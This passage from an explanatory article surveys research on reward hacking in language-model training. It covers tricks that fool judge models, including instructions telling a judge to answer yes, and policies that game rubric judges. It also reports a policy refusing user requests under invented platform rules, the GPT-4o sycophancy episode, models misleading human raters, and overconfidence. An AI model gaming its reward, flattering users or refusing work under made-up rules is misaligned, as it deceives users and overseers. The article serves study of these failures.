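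The researchers trained Master-RM-7B, in the last row, to fix this problem. They took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled these fragments as wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the fragments and 160,000 ordinary examples. The new judge rejected nearly all the empty responses, although none of the ten appeared among the fragments, and it matched GPT-4o in its agreement with people. But this training covers only one kind of trick. The researchers point out that suspicious phrases can also come at the end of an answer, such as a claim to have checked the work.

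### Predicting which flaw training will find

A judge may have many flaws, and training will not necessarily exploit the worst one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that two quantities matter together. Training can reinforce a trick only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They call the product of the two rates the trick's exposure:

exposure = how often the starting policy produces the trick × the judge's false-positive rate for it

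In their experiments, the policy wrote 256 answers per training step, so multiplying by 256 gives the expected number of rewarded tricks per step. The exposures below use this unit.

They studied 14 kinds of trick, including a lone "{", random characters, the opening "Thought process:" and instructions telling the judge to answer yes. Before any fine-tuning, only 19 of 174,760 answers sampled from their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, contained a trick, so they fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers after replacing some of them with tricks. They trained three versions of the policy and rotated each trick's share of the examples among 0.3%, 1.2% and 4.0%, so that every trick was rare in one version and common in another. This let them change how often the policy produced a trick without changing the judge.

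They then ran GRPO for 300 steps, with the judge's verdict as the only reward and no KL penalty. A hidden program compared the answers with the known solutions. For each trick, they measured the share of test answers that used it and passed the judge despite being wrong. They counted the trick as exploited when that share had risen by at least five percentage points at two checks in a row.

The policy exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the trick it exploited first had the highest exposure, which is the product of how often the policy used the trick and the trick's false-positive rate. That trick had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of the 12 runs and was the policy's most frequent trick in only 2. In 5 runs it ranked first on neither measure.

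These policies had seen many tricks in fine-tuning, in about a quarter of the examples, so the researchers also ran a cleaner test with only two tricks, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure disagreed with one of its two factors, and they recorded their predictions before training. The table shows one run for each pair.

| Judge | Trick | Share of policy's answers | Accepted by judge | Exposure | Exploited from step |
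|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that "advanced algorithms" confirm the answer | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | never |
| Qwen2.5-7B | A lone "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim that unnamed theorems prove the answer | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
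| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | never |

In all six runs, the model exploited the trick with the higher exposure first, and it started within the predicted range of steps. Exploitation seems to begin after a trick has been rewarded a few hundred times (between 234 and 804 in the main runs), so doubling the exposure roughly halves the number of steps before it begins.

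Exposure is less informative about later training. Once most of the policy's answers use one trick, an answer earns a positive advantage only if the judge accepts it more often than that trick. A rarer trick with a higher false-positive rate can then replace it, as "Thought process:" replaced "{" in the table. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies the conditions under which training favours a trick over a correct answer that earns the same reward.

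Blocking a known trick did not prevent exploitation for long. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one trick. In two of them, they blocked the trick that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same trick as it had in the original run. In the other two, they blocked the trick that the policy had originally exploited. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other before the policy found another trick.

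The false-positive rate is still a useful warning. Lyu and colleagues measured how well each score separated exploited tricks from unexploited ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Exposure scored 0.974, the false-positive rate alone 0.937, and the judge's ordinary accuracy 0.379.

The evidence comes from one small policy, one kind of mathematics problem and tricks the researchers knew in advance. Without the deliberate fine-tuning, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps. A larger policy or a longer run may find tricks nobody has listed, and auditors cannot calculate exposure for those.

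### Hard questions and accurate judges

Each main run used either hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts, or easy ones, which it had solved in five to seven. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Judges accepted the tricks equally often on both kinds of problem, so the difference must come from how much the policy gained when a trick was accepted.

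If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, GRPO gives each accepted answer an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) ÷ (8q))

The vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems and 64% on easy ones. The formula therefore gives an accepted trick an advantage of 1.87 on a hard problem, about 2.6 times the 0.70 it gives on an easy one. These advantages are slightly smaller than those in the earlier examples because this version of GRPO uses the sample standard deviation.

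Rejections widen the gap in advantages between hard and easy problems. A trick that the judge accepts 61% of the time does much better than a typical answer on hard problems, where the judge accepts one in five answers. On easy problems it does slightly worse, so training makes it rarer. Calculating advantages without dividing by the standard deviation would not remove the effect, because an accepted trick would still get an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.36 on easy ones. The hard and easy problems came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not explain all of the difference between them, although Lyu and colleagues found the same gap in advantages among problems from a single source.

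Developers have good reason to train on hard problems, because a model learns little from questions it already answers correctly. But when the model can rarely answer a question, training has few correct answers to reinforce instead of a trick that fools the judge.

The same experiments show that a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to recognise correct answers more reliably. The fine-tuned judge did better on existing answers, but policies learned to exploit it during training. The best result with it was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% with the original model as judge. Lyu and colleagues compared the same two judges.

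| | Original judge | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's ordinary answers | 93.3% | 97.9% |
| Accepts a lone "{" | 13% | 63% |
| Accepts "Thought process:" | 37% | 61% |
| Runs on hard problems with exploitation | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The accuracy figures come from testing the judge on the policy's own answers, half right and half wrong, almost none of which used tricks. Fine-tuning had made the judge better at grading answers the policy usually gave and worse at grading answers the policy rarely gave but could learn to give.

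A judge can also be both accurate and hard to fool. xVerify-0.5B was 98.5% accurate and accepted each trick on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it. xVerify gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first, and Huang and colleagues had already found such judges much harder to fool with these tricks. Newer judges also vary in how easily they are fooled. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and almost no other trick, while Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone "{" on 84.7%.

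Errors in a judge do not always lead to exploitation. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results consistent with the prediction that noisy rewards mainly slow learning, as long as they carry some information about which answers are right. A policy cannot exploit random errors, because they do not favour any particular kind of answer. It can, however, learn to produce the kinds of wrong answer that a lenient verifier systematically accepts. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact one scored every output. Training on a verifier that accepted too much lowered the true reward in every replication, and training on a second lenient verifier of a different design did even more harm.

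### Judges with a list of criteria

For open-ended questions, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions the main side effects", and reward the model according to the weighted share of criteria its answer meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and scientific questions. They compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked both against a panel of three leading models not used in training.

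At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the policy had newly satisfied according to the training judge and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. On medical questions, this share grew from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, showed the same pattern. The policy trained with the weak judge scored best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

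Judges made ordinary mistakes, giving full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a point without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

The weak judge's score kept rising and so gave no warning, but a measure based on the policy's own probabilities did. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric provided, then measured how much less probable those answers became without it. This gap stopped closing within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The measure was useful for monitoring here, although nobody has shown that it would stay useful as a reward.

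A better judge could not make up for an incomplete rubric. Even with the strong judge, models that graded by the rubric preferred the trained policy, while models that judged overall quality without a rubric preferred the untrained one. The trained policy's answers covered more points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria rewarded answers for including something, so adding claims raised the score more reliably than leaving out doubtful ones.

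### Judges that reason before they score

Reasoning before scoring might help a judge model detect tricks it would otherwise miss. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this at Meta with a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, some directly and some after writing out their reasoning. They then used these judges to train three policies on general requests.

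Policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up hacking them at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The training judge's score usually climbed to the maximum of 9, while the gold judge's score rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed this decline and allowed a higher peak. But larger judges, a KL penalty and rubrics written by the gold judge all failed to prevent the decline.

Reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters appeared to solve the problem. The gold score kept rising along with the training score, slowly at first, then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

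The researchers read the outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained this way and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. One user asked for at least 350 words on habits a person should change to become successful. The policy replied that the platform's rules did not allow it to write essays. It then announced the end of the response, added a note that the refusal was correct and well explained, and invented a rule that forbade exactly this request. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the more than 100 outputs they inspected. The gold judge gave this strategy high scores even after the researchers rewrote the judge's instructions several times to rule it out.

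The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a widely used benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. The 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on its creative-writing questions, above DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on its harder technical prompts. A policy trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. This second policy added requirements to the user's request, choosing ones its answer already met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's own.

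The judges' agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers predicted little of this.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge (100 is perfect) | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 85.1 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose |

The two 4B judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, but only the one that had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning led to high gold scores. Plausibly, that judge also picked up the gold judge's weaknesses, so the same tricks worked on both. Liu and colleagues did not test this directly. The Llama policy did this well on Arena-Hard, but the policies trained from Qwen models did not. Still, the experiment shows that scores from a second, stronger judge can rise for the same reason as scores from the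 first.

### A few true answers

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, used the model in training as its own judge. After Qwen3-4B-Base answered a GSM8K problem, they asked it "Is the answer correct?" and used the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did when they trained on the true answers.

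With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that no other answer was logically possible, or repeated the final answer over and over. Averaging the verdicts of four models made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because the policy learned wording that most of them accepted.

Giving the judge the correct answers to a small share of the problems prevented this. When Rentschler and Roberts included the answers for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. They suggest that these examples anchor the model's standard of correctness.

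The logarithmic reward may also help explain why having known answers for 1% of problems was nearly enough. Suppose that, when the judge has no answer to compare with, empty reassurance raises the probability of "Yes" from 95% to 99%. When the judge has the answer, suppose that probability is 1% for a wrong solution and 99% for a right one. The reassurance then gains 0.04 on an ordinary problem, while a wrong solution loses 4.6 on a problem with a known answer. Weighted by the frequency of each kind of problem, the two effects are about equal at 1%. Standard GRPO would weaken the effect of the larger penalty by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, but Rentschler and Roberts left out that step.

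A model's own judgement can also be useful alongside known answers. When the researchers trained a model on reading questions with known answers and also rewarded answers that the model judged the text to support, its accuracy on a separate test of faithfulness to a given text was 70.4%, compared with 61.8% after training on known answers alone. Its average accuracy on the reading questions themselves was lower, at 57.0% compared with 62.1%.

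### Checking the judge's objections

There may be no single correct answer to supply for a long biography or a complex program. Checking every claim or every possible input is impractical or impossible, but checking one specific objection is often easy. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method on this. One model writes an answer, and a second names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false date or an input that would break the program. An outside validator then checks that one point. If the objection holds, the second model earns the reward, and otherwise the writer does. *RLAC* calls the second model a critic but uses it only during training, unlike the critics that review an agent's work at run time.

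The method raised the share of correct facts in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies, checked against Wikipedia, from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact during training gave 86.7% and took 5.7 times as many checks. Training on a fixed reward model gave 72.3%. In programming, the method raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's average score over several benchmarks from 50.8% to 53.2%, while training on a fixed reward model lowered it to 49.1%.

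Both the outside validator and the continued training of the critic were necessary. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, 60.7% of the facts Qwen3-4B wrote were correct after training, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%. When they stopped training the critic, the share reached 82.5%, above the full method's 81.7%, but only because the writer had become more cautious. It stated 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the full method raised the number to 21.6. In programming, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in a few rounds, as the writer learned to avoid the errors the critic usually looked for.

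A critic that keeps learning makes such evasion harder, but the method still needs a validator that can determine whether each objection is correct. A validator can use Wikipedia to check a date of birth, but not to judge whether an essay is persuasive. It also checks only the objections the critic raises, so the model isn't penalised for any kind of error the critic never learns to look for.

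## Human approval, persuasiveness and a confident tone

Reward models in RLHF learn from people's judgements, and chatbots also collect ratings through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People can easily tell whether a reply is rude or ignores their request, but find it much harder to tell whether a long argument or a complex program is right. In those cases they can only approve what seems right to them. Training a model for approval may make it more accurate, but may also make it more agreeable or more convincing.

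### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users rather than advise them honestly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

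OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

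The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This could happen even if no single change looked harmful. Suppose the main reward favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.40, and three new rewards each favour the flattering answer by 0.15. With one new reward, the candid answer still leads by 0.25, and with two it leads by 0.10. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.05, so training makes it more common.

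The update generally did well in offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI judges its A/B tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and how people use the product. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were therefore used both as a reward in training and as evidence that the training had worked, so a model that had learned to earn thumbs-ups through flattery would have done well in the A/B test.

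Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time, but none of its pre-deployment tests tracked it. The company had to weigh the testers' impressions against good quantitative results, and it launched the update because users in the trial had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

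By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear from early use. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI knows what it changed, what its tests showed and why it launched the update, but it partly inferred why the model became more sycophantic. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May gave a more cautious "early assessment" that the combined changes may have played a part, and said that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. To measure what the thumbs-up reward contributed, OpenAI would have to train the same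 update without it and compare the two. Neither account includes such a comparison, or any figure for how much sycophancy increased. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies the general mechanism and sets out conditions under which preference data bias the reward towards sycophancy and that bias changes a model's behaviour.

OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception and hallucination block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release, and give more weight to hands-on testing and users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction could expose advice that people soon regret, but it is still a form of approval, and people can stay satisfied with advice that was wrong.

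### Raters who approved more wrong answers

ChatGPT's users were saying what they liked, and nobody had asked them to look for errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied people who were trying to find errors and earned more when they judged correctly.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could read the passage during that time. In the second task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved an algorithmic problem, and could run it on their own test cases. The raters did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

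For the reading task, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest of a problem's tests, because raters in a pilot study had usually tried only two or three simple cases. They counted a program as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average.

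| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three experiments. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the higher false-positive rate does not come from a change in which questions the model failed. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540), so they had not become careless either.

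The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and defended wrong answers more consistently. The trained programming model wrote code that was too tangled to read easily, so raters relied on running it. One of its programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear structure made the error easy to find. When Wen and colleagues trained the models on true correctness instead, correctness rose and the false-positive rate increased much less.

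In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the reading experiment. During training, the code cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, the model lacked the information to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model saw none of the story, so it usually had no way to recognise a right answer. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time.

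The critics then trained a newer model, Llama 3.1, with the general reward model, gave both models the full story and asked the policy to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original training had left it at about 50%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story. But even with the short stories, training no longer lowered accuracy while raising the reward. Wen and colleagues told the critics that the limits were deliberate, because real reviewers also work with incomplete information, but their paper does not mention these limits.

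Given the critique, the reading experiment shows only that training for approval can make a model more persuasive when neither the model nor its reward has access to the evidence, not that ordinary RLHF does this when both have access. The programming result is stronger because its reward resembled what the raters did, and a few simple test cases are a common way to check a program. However, that experiment's code also truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming training or any of the tests with human raters.

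*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval and misleading language rose together. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating of 5, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). This finding concerns the model's wording and does not show how often it deceived anyone.

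### Why preference training rewards a confident tone

Stating an answer with confidence can make it more convincing. Stated confidence is different from self-certainty, which comes from a model's token probabilities. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The models' ratings varied before preference training but were mostly high afterwards.

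To find the cause, the researchers tested reward models on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. They made two copies of an answer and added a confidence rating of 7 to 10 to one and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. When the worse answer in a pair had the high rating and the better answer had the low one, the reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than without ratings.

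Preference data rarely contain explicit confidence ratings, so reward models get little chance to learn that high confidence in a bad answer is a fault. Training then passes their bias toward high confidence on to the policy. If the policy produces the same wrong answer twice, once with a confidence rating of 9 and once with a 2, the first version gets a higher reward, and high ratings become more likely.

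Leng and colleagues tried two repairs. The first trains the reward model further, on examples that teach it to prefer high confidence in the better answer and low confidence in the worse one. The second leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its score. It removes the confidence rating, has the reward model score the bare answer, and then calculates

reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average score) × (confidence − 0.5)

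with confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the recent average score is 0.5. An answer that scores 1.0 then earns 1.4 if the model claims 90% confidence and 0.6 if it claims 10%. For an answer that scores 0, the rewards are −0.4 and 0.4.

Both repairs improved calibration, which is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers usually measure calibration error by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. Compared with ordinary preference training, the first repair lowered Llama3-8B's calibration error on GSM8K by 6.44 points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points.

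However, neither repair checks whether answers are correct. If the reward model wrongly gives an incorrect answer a high score, the second repair adds a bonus for being confident in it. The second repair also rewards extreme claims, because the reward changes linearly with confidence. For any answer that scores above average, a claim of 100% gets the highest reward, even when that much confidence isn't justified.

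### Overconfidence after training on correct answers

Rewarding only verified correctness does not make a model's confidence reliable either. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, claiming 99% confidence earns the same reward as claiming 55%. A wrong guess also scores no lower than declining to answer, so training encourages guessing.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had reason to be uncertain. Training raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0% and left a calibration error of 0.37, the same as a model with this accuracy would have if it claimed 100% confidence in every answer. Before training, the error was 0.53, because the original model was also very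 confident but was right less often. On six other sets of questions, where training barely changed accuracy, the error grew from 0.40 to 0.46.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found similarly mixed results after training Qwen3-8B on mathematics. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They also measured excess confidence, counting only groups of answers where confidence was higher than accuracy. With confidence calculated from token probabilities, the excess rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on average over five tests. With the model's stated confidence, it fell from 0.426 to 0.363, probably because confidence was already high and accuracy had more room to rise.

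But the stated confidence became less informative. Before training, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 61% of the time, counting ties as half. After training, this fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the stated confidence would have been little help to a user deciding which answers to check.

Ma and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to rewarding only correctness. Such a reward never penalises a model for putting all its probability on a single response that receives the full reward, and the model can then do the same on questions where that kind of response is wrong. The reward does not require this concentration, since a model that divides its probability among several correct responses scores just as well.

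### Scoring stated confidence against the outcome

Developers can make the reward depend on confidence by adding a penalty. The model states its confidence q, between 0 and 1, that its answer is right. A check then scores the answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the penalty is the squared difference between q and that score. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalties are as follows.

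| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025 = 0.3625 |

The higher claim does better when the answer is right, but it loses more when the answer is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

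The first part does not depend on the model's stated confidence, q, and the second is zero only when q equals p. The expected penalty is therefore smallest when the model states its true chance of being right, p. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Under the squared penalty, overstating and understating confidence by the same amount also raise the expected penalty equally.

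The rule rewards honest confidence about whatever outcome the developers choose to score. If they score a person's approval instead of a verified answer, the best confidence q is the probability that the person will approve. In the first reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters accepted 65.1% of the trained model's wrong answers, so the ideal confidence for such an answer would be about 0.65 instead of 0.

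Using the penalty alone would also create an easy trick. A model could deliberately give a wrong answer with zero confidence and receive no penalty, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance would expect to lose 0.24. The method of Damani and colleagues, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), avoids this by also rewarding correctness:

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

If a model honestly reports its chance p of being right, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p), which equals p². A 60% chance gives an expected reward of 0.36, an 80% chance gives 0.64, and a deliberately wrong answer gives 0. Damani and colleagues proved that a model maximises this reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of success.

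The logarithmic rule is also a proper scoring rule, but it does not work in this combination. It penalises a confidence q by −log q when the answer is right and by −log(1 − q) when it is wrong. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of success then has an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, so a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0, would do better. The same is true for every chance of success below about 65%. This happens because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit, whereas the squared penalty never exceeds 1.

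The next table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. An error of 0 means perfect calibration.

| Training and test questions | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, same kind of question | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
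| Mathematics, same kind of question | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Good calibration alone does not make confidence useful. A model that claimed 62% confidence in every HotpotQA answer would be almost perfectly calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. RLCR also made confidence better at distinguishing them. On HotpotQA, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 50% to 69%.

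The new reward improved calibration more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on correctness alone to analyse its uncertainty first, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without this analysis. When choosing among several answers to a question, weighting votes by the RLCR model's confidence also gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote. On unfamiliar questions, though, its calibration error was still large, at 0.21 to 0.25, and the model sometimes expressed high confidence in two answers that could not both be right.

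### The dispute over accuracy

In Damani and colleagues' main comparisons, RLCR lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point on the kind of question used in training. Ma and colleagues found larger drops when they tested RLCR on Qwen3-8B. On the 2024 AIME, for example, the RLCR model scored 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for a model trained with GRPO on correctness alone.

They argue that calibration and accuracy conflict during training. Training can improve an overconfident model's calibration by making its more confident responses less common. If those responses are right more often than the others, accuracy falls. This argument is about the direction of a training step, while Damani and colleagues' proof is about the best possible final policy, so both can be correct.

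Combining the rewards for correctness and calibration can also lead GRPO to discourage correct reasoning. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how GRPO compares each response's combined reward with the average for its group. Suppose seven of eight responses are right, six with 95% confidence and one with 30%, and the wrong response has 95% confidence. The rewards are 0.9975 for each right response with 95% confidence, 0.51 for the one with 30%, and −0.9025 for the wrong response. The average is 0.70, so the response with 30% confidence gets a negative advantage, which is −0.30 after dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the whole response less probable, including its correct reasoning, even though only its confidence was too low.

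Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), rewards a response's reasoning and answer separately from its stated confidence. The reward for the reasoning and answer depends only on correctness, so in this example the hesitant response's reasoning gets an advantage of +0.38. The reward for the stated confidence depends on its distance from a target, which is the average of the response's own outcome and the share of the group's responses that were correct. The target includes the group's result because it is less subject to chance than a single outcome.

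DCPO uses the plain distance from this target instead of the squared distance, which weakens the incentive for honesty. If 60% of a group is right, the target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one. A model that cannot tell which of its responses are right does best by always claiming a confidence of 0.8, which gives an average distance of 0.20, compared with 0.24 for an honest 0.6. With squared distance, 0.6 would be best.

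DCPO nevertheless did well in practice. The table shows averages over five mathematics tests.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Source of confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Token probabilities | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| Correctness only | Stated by the model | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | Stated by the model | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated by the model | 60.8% | 0.128 |

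The first two rows show that the size of the trade-off depends on the comparison. RLCR was 3.9 points less accurate than the correctness-only model when that model did not have to state its confidence, but only 0.9 points less accurate when it did. In the second comparison, RLCR was more accurate on three of the five tests and less accurate on the two AIME tests, which have only 30 problems each.

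Other results in the same paper are less favourable to RLCR. It averaged 48.2% on three programming tests, compared with 51.4% for training on correctness alone and 51.5% for DCPO. With the larger Qwen3-14B, RLCR averaged 59.8% on the mathematics tests, compared with 64.3% for training on correctness alone and 64.5% for DCPO. RLCR therefore seems to risk reducing accuracy, but DCPO's results suggest that calibration can improve without that loss.

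*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that under both methods, the models also tended to state only a few confidence values, so right and wrong answers often shared the same one. Writing the confidence as text also adds random variation. If a model should claim 0.6 but randomly alternates between 0.4 and 0.8, its expected squared penalty rises from 0.24 to 0.28.

Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculates

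confidence = probability of the high token ÷ (probability of the high token + probability of the low token)

This number can take any value between 0 and 1 and involves no random choice, so training can directly reduce its squared distance from a target like DCPO's without relying on the model to generate a better number by chance. CREDO also gives more weight to confident mistakes and unexpected successes when training the model's answers. In Fan and colleagues' tests on mathematics and programming, it was more accurate and better calibrated than the methods they compared it with, including RLCR and DCPO.

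## Rewarding completed steps and other visible work

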